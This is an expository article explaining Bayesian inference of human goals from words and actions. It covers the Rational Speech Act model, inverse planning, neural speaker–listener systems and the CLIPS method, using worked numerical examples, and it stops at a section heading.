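# Language models as speakers and listeners in Bayesian inference of human goals

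## Inferring a goal from what someone says: the Bayesian model

Bayesian goal inference uses what a person says and does to estimate the probability of each goal they might have. Most instructions leave something open, so an assistant usually needs this kind of inference. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Can you hold that door?" The words don't specify whether the speaker means the door they have just passed or the one ahead, but listeners rarely have much trouble finding the right one because they consider where the speaker is going.

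Two lines of research in cognitive science put this kind of reasoning into mathematical form. The rational speech act (RSA) model deals with words, and inverse planning deals with actions. In both, the researcher first writes down how a sensible person with a given goal would behave, then uses Bayes' rule to get from the observed behaviour back to the goal. For a goal g and a piece of evidence e (a sentence, say, or a step to the left), the rule is

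$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before seeing the evidence. P(e | g) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would have produced that evidence. The left side is the posterior. The denominator adds up the product P(e | g)P(g) for every goal under consideration, so that the posteriors sum to one. Most of the formulas below omit it and replace the equals sign with ∝, which means "proportional to". Nearly all the difficulty is in specifying the likelihood, because that requires a theory of how people with goals talk and move.

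### Speakers and listeners who anticipate each other

Frank and Goodman introduced the RSA model in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners infer more than a sentence's literal content because they assume that speakers are trying to be truthful, informative and economical. The model represents this reasoning with three imagined people, each defined in terms of the one before.

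The literal listener uses only the conventional meaning of the words. Let M(u, g) be 1 if the utterance u is true of g and 0 if it is not. Then

$$L_0(g \mid u) \propto M(u,g)\,P(g)$$

If all goals are equally likely beforehand, the literal listener spreads belief evenly over everything the words fit.

The pragmatic speaker has a particular g in mind and chooses words by predicting their effect on the literal listener:

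$$S_1(u \mid g) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\log L_0(g \mid u) - C(u))\big)$$

The inner bracket is the utility of the utterance. It is high when the words would lead a literal listener to g, and it falls as C(u), the effort of producing the words, rises. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker prefers utterances with higher utility. As α increases, the speaker goes from often choosing a worse utterance to almost always choosing the best one.

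The pragmatic listener then reasons back from the words to the speaker's choice:

$$L_1(g \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid g)\,P(g)$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with the pragmatic speaker as the likelihood.

Modellers have some freedom in defining the cost. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) sets it to the logarithm of the utterance's length, which simplifies the speaker's rule to (L₀/length)^α, so a description twice as long must be twice as informative to get the same weight. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) also mentions length, along with a grammar that assigns high cost to ungrammatical strings and a language model that does the same for unusual ones. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, separate cost from salience, the ease with which an expression comes to mind. A more rational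 speaker should try harder to save effort, but has no reason to choose the first words that come to mind more often. They therefore put salience outside the part of the formula that α scales. This distinction matters for language models, because their probabilities reflect how common a phrase is at least as much as how much effort it takes to say.

### The red key

A room contains a red key, a red cup and a blue key. Someone wants one of them and can say one word: "red", "key", "cup" or "blue". Before they speak, each object is equally likely to be the one they want, and all four words are equally easy to say. Frank and Goodman's example, with blue and green shapes, has the same structure. The literal listener's beliefs after each word are as follows.

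| Word heard | Red key | Red cup | Blue key |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "key" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "cup" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "blue" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On hearing "red", the literal listener is stuck at 0.50 for the red key and 0.50 for the red cup.

With α = 1 and no costs, the speaker's weight for each word is the number in the table, and dividing by the column total gives the speaker's probabilities. A person who wants the red key can say "red" or "key", each with weight 0.50, and so says each half the time. A person who wants the red cup can say "red", with weight 0.50, or "cup", with weight 1. The total is 1.50, so this person says "red" with probability 0.33 and "cup" with probability 0.67. A person who wants the blue key never says "red".

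When the pragmatic listener hears "red", it compares the probability that a speaker would say "red" if they wanted the red key (0.50) with the probability if they wanted the red cup (0.33). Dividing each by their sum, 0.83, gives 0.60 for the key and 0.40 for the cup. The key is more likely because a speaker who wanted the cup would have used a better word two times in three.

With α = 4, each weight goes to the fourth power. For the red key, both words now have weight 0.0625, so the probability of "red" stays at 0.50. For the red cup, "red" has weight 0.0625 and "cup" has weight 1, so the probability of "red" is 0.0625/1.0625, or about 0.06. The listener compares 0.50 with 0.06 and assigns probability 0.89 to the red key and 0.11 to the red cup. *Colors in Context* (2017) makes the general point that the more reliably a speaker picks the best word, the more a listener should infer when the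 speaker picks a different one.

Costs and priors can cancel or reverse the inference. If saying "cup" has a cost of log 2 (about 0.69), its weight at α = 1 drops from 1 to 0.50, the same as that of "red", and the listener returns to an even split between the cup and the key. The same happens at any other α. Without that cost, the likelihoods at α = 1 favor the key by three to two. The listener will still favor the cup if they initially thought it more than one and a half times as likely as the key, for example because the person is holding a kettle.

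Theory does little to determine the value of α. Scontras and colleagues report that most published models use values between 0 and 20, usually fitted to data, and that no particular value has an independent justification. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) proved in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* that the back-and-forth between speaker and listener maximises the sum of two terms, the randomness of the speaker's word choice and α times the expected utility. α therefore sets how much weight precision gets relative to the effort of choosing words carefully. This helps explain what α means but doesn't give its value, which can change what an assistant should do. With the same word and the same room, it would be sensible to ask "the key?" before moving if the probability is 0.60, but probably to hand the key over if it is 0.89. Another round of the same reasoning would raise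 the probability again.

Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking 206 participants to bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and 263 others to bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. A separate group was told only that the speaker had used some unknown word, and their bets served as the prior. The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' at 0.99. The second figure is somewhat inflated because it includes cases where the prediction is 0 or 100 and literal meaning (or a lone candidate) settles the matter. Without those cases, the correlation is 0.87. Later experiments with similar one-shot games on the web suggest that listeners may reason less pragmatically than the original fit implied. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) added a baseline that the first study lacked,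 a listener who relies on literal word meaning. It seems safest to treat the RSA model as a precise account of what a cooperative speaker's choice of words would reveal, and to leave open how closely a given speaker fits it.

### Actions as evidence

People who want something usually start moving towards it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treated movement in the way that the RSA model treats words: work out what a roughly rational person would do for each goal, and then invert. The standard form of the action model is the Boltzmann rule:

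$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\,Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\,Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here s is the current state of the world, and Q_g(s, a) is the expected total cost of reaching the goal g if the next action is a, as computed by a planning program. The parameter β plays the same role for actions as α does for speech. At β = 0 the person moves at random, and as β rises the person follows the lowest-cost route more closely.

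Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of an agent moving through a maze with three marked locations, A, B and C. They paused each animation partway and asked how likely each location was to be the agent's goal. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and others had a wall with a gap. When the agent walked around a wall with a gap, participants rated B, which lay beyond the gap, as less likely than when the agent took the same path around a solid wall. As in the red key example, the agent had passed up a move that would have been better if B were its goal. The version of the model that best fitted these judgements allowed the agent to change its goal along the way, which matched how quickly participants revised their ratings when the path turned.

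Words and actions can go into a single posterior. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, did this for a human and a robot working as a team. For one person acting alone, their formula comes down to

$$P(g \mid u, a_{1:T}) \propto P(g)\;P(u \mid \pi_g)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, \pi_g)$$

where π_g is the plan for reaching g. The prior multiplies the likelihood of the utterance and the likelihood of every action up to time T.

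Suppose that the person in the room says "red" and then steps left. The cup is three steps to the left and the red key three steps to the right. Someone who wants the cup needs 3 steps if they start left and 5 if they start right (one step right, then four left), and the numbers are reversed for someone who wants the key. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives a step to the left a probability of 0.88 if the goal is the cup and 0.12 if it is the key. After the word "red", the probabilities were 0.40 for the cup and 0.60 for the key. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the step gives 0.35 and 0.07, or 0.83 and 0.17 after normalising, so the cup is now the more likely goal. With β = 0.5, which assumes that people take the shortest route less reliably, the probability of the cup rises only to 0.64.

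The multiplication is valid only if the choice of words carries no further information about the steps once the goal and plan are fixed. The formula includes the plan for this reason, since two plans for the same goal can call for different requests. For example, a person who means to fetch the key alone but needs a door unlocked will ask about the door, while a person who would rather wait will ask for the key. If several plans could serve one goal, the calculation has to sum over all of them, weighting each by its probability. Ying and colleagues avoid this by computing a single plan per goal.

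The researchers compared the resulting posteriors with the judgements of 120 people who watched 20 short scenes of a human and a robot collecting coloured gems. Only half of the people were given the spoken instruction. The model's posteriors correlated with people's judgements at 0.96, and the instructions made the inferences faster and less uncertain. But the researchers built the scenes and wrote the instructions themselves, so the result shows that the model agrees with people in a small world with four possible goals, and is weaker evidence that it would agree with them about everyday requests.

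### What the modeller has to write by hand

Classical models of this kind have three limits, all of which come from what a person must supply before the calculation can start.

The model needs a fixed list of utterances, and the speaker's probabilities depend on every alternative in the list, including the ones nobody says. If "cup" is removed from the list in the red key example, a person who wants the cup can only say "red", while a person who wants the red key still says "red" half the time. A listener who hears "red" should then put 0.67 on the *cup*. Adding two-word phrases such as "red key" to the original list, with no penalty for length, lowers the probability of the key from 0.60 to 0.56. Scontras and colleagues concede that the field has no settled practice for choosing the alternatives. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020) traces one workaround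 through earlier systems, which sample a manageable number of utterances from a simpler speaker model and do the exact calculation on those. Real speakers add a further difficulty because they say more than they need to. Monroe and Potts (2015), in *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, give the example of someone who mentions a man's beard and his sweater when either would have identified him.

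Another limitation is the hand-written lexicon, a table of which words are true of which things. A table for four words and three objects needs twelve entries, but nobody can write one for ordinary English. Monroe and Potts name this as the obstacle that kept the RSA model out of practical language processing. They instead learned the word meanings from a corpus of human descriptions of furniture and people.

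The last is the enumerated set of goals. Baker and colleagues used three marked locations, and Ying and colleagues used four gems. Because the posterior must sum to one over the listed goals, a goal missing from the list can never gain probability, and the model gives no warning of the omission. If the person in the room wanted a pair of red scissors from a drawer, the listener would still divide all the probability between the key and the cup.

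Language models can partly ease each of these problems, and researchers can use them at several points in the calculation. A language model can score utterances by giving the probability that a person with a given plan would use exactly these words, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS). It can translate a sentence into a goal specification, which states the goal in a formal language that a planner can use. It can propose the candidate goals, so that nobody has to list them in advance. It can serve as the literal listener, replacing the lexicon with its own estimate of what the words fit. Or it can replace the whole listener, taking in the sentence and the situation and returning a goal without an explicit speaker model.

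### How a language model assigns a probability to a sentence

Scoring depends on a property that all the usual language models share. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole sentence u, made up of tokens w₁ to wₙ and following some context c, is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

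$$P(u \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. The last token must be an end-of-utterance marker. Otherwise the product gives the probability that a sentence *begins* this way, and "Pass the red" would always score at least as high as "Pass the red key". In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

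To use this as an utterance likelihood, the researcher puts a description of a goal or plan into the context and has the language model score the words the person said. As an example with invented figures, suppose the context describes a person who wants the red key, and the sentence is "Pass the red key". The model might give "Pass" 0.2, "the" 0.5, "red" 0.4, "key" 0.9 and the end marker 0.5, for a product of 0.018. If the context describes a person who wants the red cup instead, perhaps only the probability of "key" changes, to 0.01, and the product falls to 0.0002. Bayes' rule needs only the ratio between the two products, here ninety to one, so it doesn't matter that both are tiny. The sentence "Pass the red one" would score about the same in both contexts and so would hardly change the posterior.

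This method does not need an explicit list of alternatives. The probabilities of all possible token sequences sum to one, so the probability of the actual sentence is already normalized against every other sentence the person might have said. Unlike the pragmatic speaker model, the product rule does not by itself make an informative sentence more probable than a vague one. If the language model favors informative sentences, it learned to do so from text, or the researcher built that preference into the context.

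A model's training also affects what its probabilities mean. A base model is trained only to predict the next words in a very large collection of documents, so its scores estimate how often people continue a text in a given way, which is close to what an utterance likelihood should be. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on examples of good answers, and often on human ratings. This later training rewards responses that raters like and tends to concentrate probability on a few approved phrasings, so a high score may reflect how good an answer is more than how often people say it. The calculation also needs a model of the person making the request, who may well be curt or careless, but instruction tuning trains the model to write like the assistant who replies.

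Base models are less convenient than instruction-tuned models, which can usually follow a plain description of the task. A base model tends to need a pattern to continue, so the prompt has to contain worked examples. Ying and colleagues used examples that paired planned actions with sentences a person might use to ask for them. They note that any model that assigns probabilities to strings of tokens would have worked in principle. They chose Curie, one of the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, because they found its scores for utterances reasonably well calibrated and did not need the more realistic sentences that larger models could write.

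## Neural speakers and listeners trained on task data

Researchers first replaced the hand-written lexicon with neural networks, programs that adjust many numbers until their outputs fit a set of examples. One network learned from human-written descriptions how to describe things, another learned to interpret such descriptions, and the RSA calculation used both networks. Andreas and Klein (2016) built an early version of this design in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, and several later systems follow it closely.

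### Proposing descriptions and scoring them

Andreas and Klein used a game in which both players see two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker writes a description, and both win if the listener picks the right scene. In one pair, the target shows an owl in a hat sitting in a tree, and the other scene has no tree. Mentioning the owl's hat would be accurate but not much help, so a good description says the owl is in a tree.

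The literal speaker, S₀, is a captioning network that receives one scene and writes a sentence about it without seeing the other scene. Andreas and Klein trained it on captions from a collection of 10,020 scenes, part of which they held back for development and testing. Each scene had up to six captions, written without reference to other scenes. The literal listener, L₀, receives a description and two scenes and gives each scene a probability. Andreas and Klein trained it by pairing each caption's scene with a random one and rewarding the network for picking the scene the caption described. Neither network learned from examples of people playing the game, so any pragmatic behavior has to come from combining the two.

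Ideally, the pragmatic speaker would search all possible sentences for the one most likely to lead L₀ to the target, but a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word strings. If a sentence's score breaks down into scores for its words, a program can sometimes search a space that large efficiently by building the best sentence piece by piece. The listener network scores only complete descriptions, so Andreas and Klein instead drew a sample of captions from the literal speaker, scored each with the literal listener, and kept the best.

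Relying on the listener's score alone has a further risk. An imperfect network may respond strongly to a string of words that no person would write, and a search for the highest score tends to find such strings. The final score therefore includes both networks:

$$\text{score}(u) = S_0(u \mid g)^{\lambda}\; L_0(g \mid u)^{1-\lambda}$$

The first factor measures how likely a speaker is to say the sentence, and the second how likely a listener is to understand it. Andreas and Klein set λ to only 0.02, but even this small exponent gives the speaker some influence, because the probabilities of whole sentences differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sentence about the tree has a speaker probability of 10⁻⁶ and a listener probability of 0.90. It scores 0.68. A garbled string with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.99 scores 0.50, and the sentence about the hat, with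 10⁻⁵ and 0.50, scores 0.40. The literal speaker plays the role of the cost C(u) in the RSA model, because it lowers the scores of improbable sentences.

People then played the listener on 200 pairs of scenes that differed by up to four objects, and on 200 hard pairs that differed by exactly one. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Source of the description | All pairs (%) | Hard pairs (%) |
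|---|---|---|
| Literal speaker | 64 | 53 |
| Earlier network trained to contrast images | 69 | 58 |
| Literal speaker, re-scored by the listener | 81 | 68 |

The re-scored captions were as fluent as the literal speaker's, at 4.8 on a five-point scale. The improvement depends on having enough candidates. In development tests, accuracy rose from 66% with one candidate (and therefore no choice) to 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. A network trained to produce the re-scored captions directly did little better than the literal speaker.

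### Turning a speaker into a listener

An assistant is usually the listener, whose calculation is harder than the speaker's. A speaker only has to find the best sentence, while a listener using Bayes' rule needs the probability of the actual sentence under every goal. *Colors in Context* presents two ways to get these probabilities from trained networks, using a game in which a speaker describes one of three color patches. The corpus has 53,365 messages from 948 games between people.

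The shorter way starts from a trained speaker. If all three colors are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$L_S(g \mid u) = \frac{S_0(u \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} S_0(u \mid g')}$$

The only sum is over the three colors.

The longer way is the full RSA calculation, with a trained network as the literal listener and no costs. The difficult step is the pragmatic speaker:

$$S_1(u \mid g) = \frac{L_0(g \mid u)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{u'} L_0(g \mid u')^{\alpha}}$$

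The denominator sums over every possible utterance, so the problem of alternatives arises again. The researchers approximated the sum by drawing eight descriptions of each color from the speaker network and adding the one the person used. They repeated this eight times with fresh samples and averaged the results.

In one of their examples, the colors are an ordinary blue, a bright cyan and a purplish brown, and the speaker says "blue" to mean the ordinary blue. The trained listener assigns a 91% probability to the cyan. The sampled alternatives show that the ordinary blue is hard to describe to this listener, which also picks the cyan for "true blue" and "light blue", while several descriptions work well for the cyan. The derived speaker therefore says "blue" 41% of the time for the ordinary blue and 19% of the time for the cyan, so the pragmatic listener assigns a 68% probability to the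 ordinary blue.

The researchers also blended listeners by raising their probabilities to exponents that sum to one:

$$L_{\text{blend}}(g \mid u) \propto L_0(g \mid u)^{b}\; L_1(g \mid u)^{1-b}$$

The answer comes only from the trained listener at b = 1 and only from the pragmatic listener at b = 0. The best value in their search was −0.15, which moves the answer further from the trained listener's than the pragmatic calculation alone would. In the red key example, the literal listener gave 0.50 and the pragmatic listener gave 0.60, so a b of 0.5 would give 0.55 and a b of −0.15 would give 0.61.

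Accuracies on the development data were as follows.

| Listener | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained listener, L₀ | 83.30 |
| Derived from the trained speaker, L_S | 80.51 |
| Pragmatic listener, L₁ | 83.95 |
| Blend of L₀ and L₁ | 83.98 |
| Blend of L₀ and L_S | 84.72 |
| Blend of all three | 84.84 |
| People | 90.40 |

On the test data, the full blend raised accuracy from 85.08% to 86.98%, against 91.08% for people, closing a little under a third of the gap. Most of the improvement came from the speaker network, even though the listener derived from it was the weakest on its own. RSA's back-and-forth reasoning added only 0.65 points to the trained listener. The speaker network helped more partly because it received all three colors as input, while the listener network had to predict a region of color space from the words alone. For "drab green not the bluer one", the trained listener's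 prediction fell almost exactly on the wrong green. The listener derived from the speaker assigned 94% probability to the right one, because the speaker had learned which of two greens people call drab when they see both. The human descriptions were also pragmatic to begin with, so the speaker network could learn some of that behavior from its data.

### Instructions with several steps

*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) applied re-scoring to sequences of actions. In one example, the listener is told to walk along the blue carpet and that it will pass two objects. Several routes pass two objects, and the trained listener takes a long one that ends at a sofa. The pragmatic listener stops earlier, because a speaker who wanted the long route would more likely have said "go to the sofa".

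The listener network proposes 40 action sequences, and the speaker network scores how well each explains the words. The system picks the sequence r with the highest value of

$$S_0(u \mid r)^{\lambda}\; L_0(r \mid u)^{1-\lambda}$$

In a virtual building with patterned hallways, this raised accuracy from 68.4% to 71.6% on single sentences and from 24.8% to 34.1% on whole routes, where misreading one sentence can cause errors in the rest. In three other domains, the gains were 2.3 points for mixing liquids, 1.8 for moving figures and 0 for rearranging shapes.

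These gains could come from using more networks, since averaging several usually helps. To check this, the researchers compared 20 listener networks with a mix of ten listeners and ten speakers. The mix scored higher in all four domains, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. This comparison is better evidence for the value of a speaker model than the color results are, although the margins are small.

The same procedure helped much more in reverse, when the speaker proposed directions and the listener scored them. People then tried to follow the directions for 50 action sequences in each domain.

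| Domain | Trained speaker (%) | Re-scored speaker (%) | Human-written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways | 62.8 | 75.2 | 73.2 |
| Liquids | 29.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| Figures | 31.3 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| Shapes | 60.0 | 88.0 | 66.0 |

The speaker probably gains more because it can replace an ambiguous draft with a clearer one, while the listener has to work with the sentence it gets. The listener's smaller gains are the relevant ones for inferring goals.

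Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, applied the listener's version to realistic indoor scenes, with instructions averaging 29 words. The best λ was close to 1, so the choice among the 40 candidate routes depended mostly on the speaker's score. Dropping the listener's score made little difference. Their system reached the goal 53.5% of the time in unfamiliar buildings, 30 percentage points more than earlier systems, but extra training data and a simpler set of moves also contributed to that result. Re-scoring can't select a route that the listener network didn't propose, much as the classical model can't infer a goal missing from its list.

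### From the immediate request to the underlying preference

All of these systems infer what the person wants done now. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) inferred a reward function, which represents why the person wants it and also predicts choices the person has not yet faced. Suppose a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight is expensive. The choice alone fits a preference for JetBlue and a preference for expensive flights equally well, but the wording makes the preference for JetBlue more likely.

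Lin and colleagues describe each flight by eight numbers for features such as carrier, price and number of stops. A customer's preferences θ are eight weights, and the reward of a flight is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. The speaker is a mixture of two tendencies:

$$P(u \mid \theta, c) = m\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, c) + (1-m)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

Here c is the set of flights on offer. The action term describes a customer who only wants the assistant to pick the right flight today:

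$$P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, c) = \sum_{f} P_{\text{refer}}(u \mid f, c)\,P_{\text{opt}}(f \mid \theta, c)$$

P_opt is the Boltzmann rule applied to flights, with β set to infinity so that the customer always means the best one. P_refer is a pragmatic speaker built on a trained listener, and it favors words that would lead that listener to flight f. The reward term describes a customer who states general preferences regardless of which flights are available. The weight m sets the balance between P_refer and the reward term, and Lin and colleagues used 0.5.

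For example, the speaker could be either of two equally likely customers, one who likes JetBlue and one who likes expensive flights (these figures are also invented). Both want the same flight, so the action term gives "the JetBlue flight" a probability of 0.30 for each. The reward term gives it 0.20 for the first customer and 0.02 for the second. The mixture gives it 0.25 and 0.16, so the probability that the speaker is the customer who likes JetBlue is 0.61. That probability would be 0.91 with the reward term alone and 0.50 with the action term alone. The mixture accounts for the fact that the customer may have said "JetBlue" only to identify the flight.

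The researchers tested this on FlightPref, a dataset of 2,568 utterances from 813 games. In each game, one player received a hidden set of preferences and asked for flights, while the other booked them and earned more if they needed fewer requests. After each utterance, the model updated its posterior over θ and used its mean to choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, where chance accuracy is 33%.

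| Model | Accuracy on new flights (%) |
|---|---|
| Action term only | 52.8 |
| Reward term only | 57.8 |
| Both terms | 59.1 |

The full model improves on the action-only model by 12% in relative terms. That comparison matters because earlier work on learning rewards from language mostly treated an utterance as a description of an action. The gain over the reward-only model is only 1.3 points, though it grows as utterances accumulate. People tend to repeat the features they care about most, while each new choice of flight gives some information about all eight features. Lin and colleagues also tried estimating preferences directly from the words, without computing how likely a speaker was to choose them over other utterances. The two versions scored 53.6% and 52.7%, about four to five points below the reward-only speaker model.

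For comparison, a model given the exact weights of three randomly chosen features and nothing about the other five would score 60.2%. The evaluation used the 91 highest-scoring games, so the requests were probably clearer than most. Even so, the trained listener picked the right flight only 74% of the time, and its mistakes carried over into the inferred preferences.

### Training data for each task

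All of these systems except Andreas and Klein's needed examples of the task they would perform. The color networks were trained on 15,665 rounds of the color game, and the indoor navigation system used about 21,500 human instructions. Lin and colleagues started from BERT, a language model trained on general text, but still had to train it further on their own flight games. They took the speaker's alternative utterances from the same data. A speaker network trained on flight requests gives no usable probability for a request about a kitchen. Fried, Andreas and Klein warn that even within a task, their networks' scores may be unreliable for inputs unlike the training examples.

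Researchers reduced the burden of collecting training data. Andreas and Klein needed only ordinary captions, which are easier to collect than games, though the captions still described the same kind of scenes that the game used. The indoor navigation system used its speaker network to write instructions for new routes and trained the listener on those too, but the speaker first had to learn from human instructions.

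General-purpose models can now play some of these games without task data. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, gave the color game to models that accept both images and text, with no training on the task. The best model scored 87.5%, people scored 90.0%, and the weakest model scored 36.1%, close to chance. These figures cover the whole corpus and include the players' full dialogues, so they aren't directly comparable with the 86.98% above. When each patch became a grid of nine colors, the best model's score fell to 66.5%, while people scored 92.7%.

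Inferring preferences over several rounds was harder for such models. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) adapted the flight task so that the assistant learned only which flight the user chose, with no utterance to interpret. An exact Bayesian calculation reached 81% accuracy after five rounds. Three small instruction-tuned models, without further training, reached 37% or 38%, barely changed from the first round.

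## A language model as the speaker: cooperative language-guided inverse plan search

A language model trained on enough general text can estimate the probability of a request about keys or dinner plates without further training on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used one this way in cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS). A planning program works out what a person with each possible goal would want done, and the language model estimates how likely that person would be to say what the assistant heard. The researchers only had to write the language model a prompt with 12 or 18 examples, whereas the color game's networks needed thousands of rounds of play.

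The main test is Doors, Keys & Gems, a grid puzzle. A person wants one of four gems, some of which are behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own color and then disappears. A robot can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems. Both players see the whole map, but only the person knows which gem they want.

### From a goal to a sentence

CLIPS is built on a generative model, a step-by-step account of how a goal leads to actions and words. The steps are as follows.

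1. The person has a goal g. The prior gives every goal on a fixed list the same probability.
2. The person works out a joint plan π, which covers their own actions and the robot's.
3. At each turn the person acts according to the plan and, with a fixed probability, also speaks.
4. To decide what to say, the person looks ahead along the plan for a set number of steps. This is the rollout, and it gives a list of future actions.
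5. The person keeps only the salient actions, such as handing over a key, and picks a random subset of up to K of them. The subset is the command c, written in a formal notation.
6. The language model turns the command c into an English utterance u.

The joint plan in step 2 is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every pair of actions in every state. It extends the Boltzmann rule from one person to two players:

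$$\pi(a^h, a^r \mid s) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\,Q_\pi(s, a^h, a^r))}{\sum_{\tilde a^h, \tilde a^r} \exp(-\beta\,Q_\pi(s, \tilde a^h, \tilde a^r))}$$

Here a^h is the human's action, a^r is the robot's, and Q_π is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after both. CLIPS assumes that the human plans for the pair as if they were a single agent, and expects the robot to do its part. In a fuller model, the human would reason about the robot's beliefs, the robot would reason about that reasoning, and so on. Game theory defines solutions to such problems, but they are usually intractable to compute and may assume more calculation than people do.

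Ying and colleagues, who built an earlier version of the system, admit that it is peculiar to assume the two players already share a plan, because they would then have no reason to talk about it. They defend the assumption as an approximation that saves computation by letting an observer infer the goal without tracking each player's beliefs separately.

One example of a command for step 6 is (handover you me key1) where (iscolor key1 blue), which the prompt pairs with "Hand me the blue key." Another example pairs an unlocking action that specifies no color with "Can you unlock the door for me?", so the language model also has an example of a vague request. "Key1" is a placeholder for any key that fits the description. Two plans that use different red keys therefore lead to the same command, and a listener can't distinguish them by the request alone.

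The language model's input contains only the command and the examples, not the map or the goal, so the model doesn't have to work out a route or decide which key would be useful. It only estimates how someone would phrase a request whose content is already settled. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose base models for this because such models give more spread-out probabilities.

### The probability of the words given a plan

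The robot hears the utterance but not the command behind it. To get the utterance likelihood for a plan, CLIPS adds up every command that could have led to those words:

$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid \pi)$$

The language model supplies P(u | c). P(c | π) is the probability that a person with this plan would choose this command.

The following example uses invented numbers. Gem A is behind a red door, gem C is behind a blue door, and gem B is behind one door of each color. Before the person speaks, all three gems are equally likely to be the goal, and the robot fetches the keys. The person says, "Can you get the red key?" Suppose the language model gives this sentence a probability of 0.02 given the command {red}, 0.001 given {red, blue}, and 0.0002 given {blue}.

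A person who wants gem A needs only the red key, so the only possible command is {red}, and the likelihood is 0.02. For gem C, the likelihood is 0.0002. A person who wants gem B could ask for the red key, the blue key or both, and the random choice makes these three commands equally likely. The likelihood for gem B is therefore (0.02 + 0.001 + 0.0002)/3, or about 0.0071.

| Goal | Possible commands | Likelihood of the request | Posterior |
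|---|---|---|---|
| Gem A | {red} | 0.0200 | 0.73 |
| Gem B | {red}, {blue}, {red, blue} | 0.0071 | 0.26 |
| Gem C | {blue} | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

Gem B is still a serious possibility because people often mention only part of what they need.

The person then steps towards the blue door. Suppose this step has probability 0.2 under the plan for gem A and 0.6 under the plans for gems B and C. Multiplying and normalizing gives 0.48 for gem A, 0.51 for gem B and 0.01 for gem C. The words had almost ruled out gem C, the step counted against gem A, and gem B fits both reasonably well.

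CLIPS repeats this update at every turn. It stores a list of hypotheses, each with a weight w_i, and changes the weights by the rule

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \; P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi_i)\; P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi_i)$$

It then divides the weights by their total. If the person says nothing, it leaves out the first factor. The full algorithm also includes the probability of speaking at all and the probability of the new state of the world, but these cancel here because they are the same for every hypothesis.

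Each of the 16 hypotheses in the gridworld pairs one of the four gems with one of four sets of action costs, because people sometimes ask for help that would be inefficient if both players' effort counted equally. All four sets make picking up a key five times as costly for the person as for the robot, and two also make unlocking a door costly for the robot. The system also averages over 33 values of β from 1/8 to 32 and updates their probabilities as the person moves, so it soon treats someone who wanders as a less reliable planner.

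### Why the robot doesn't learn from its own actions

The joint plan also gives probabilities for the robot's actions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why multiplying those in as well would mislead the robot. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the robot has waited for one turn. The joint plan might have the robot wait with probability 0.9 if the person can reach the gem alone, and with probability 0.1 if the gem requires help. If the robot counted its own waiting as evidence, it would favor the first gem by nine to one. After a second turn of waiting, the ratio would be 81 to one, and the robot would become more certain with each further turn that the person did not need help.

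The robot's actions come from its own program, which has no access to the person's plan, so they carry no information about that plan. CLIPS therefore treats them as interventions, which are changes imposed from outside the model. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for causal reasoning, the posterior conditions on do(a^r) instead of a^r, which removes the probability of the robot's action from the product. The action still affects the inference indirectly. If the robot hands over a key, the situation changes, and CLIPS evaluates the person's next move against plans that start from the new situation.

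Ying and colleagues modeled an outsider who watches a human and a robot that already share a plan. The calculation is different for this observer because the robot's moves are evidence too.

### Choosing what to do before the goal is certain

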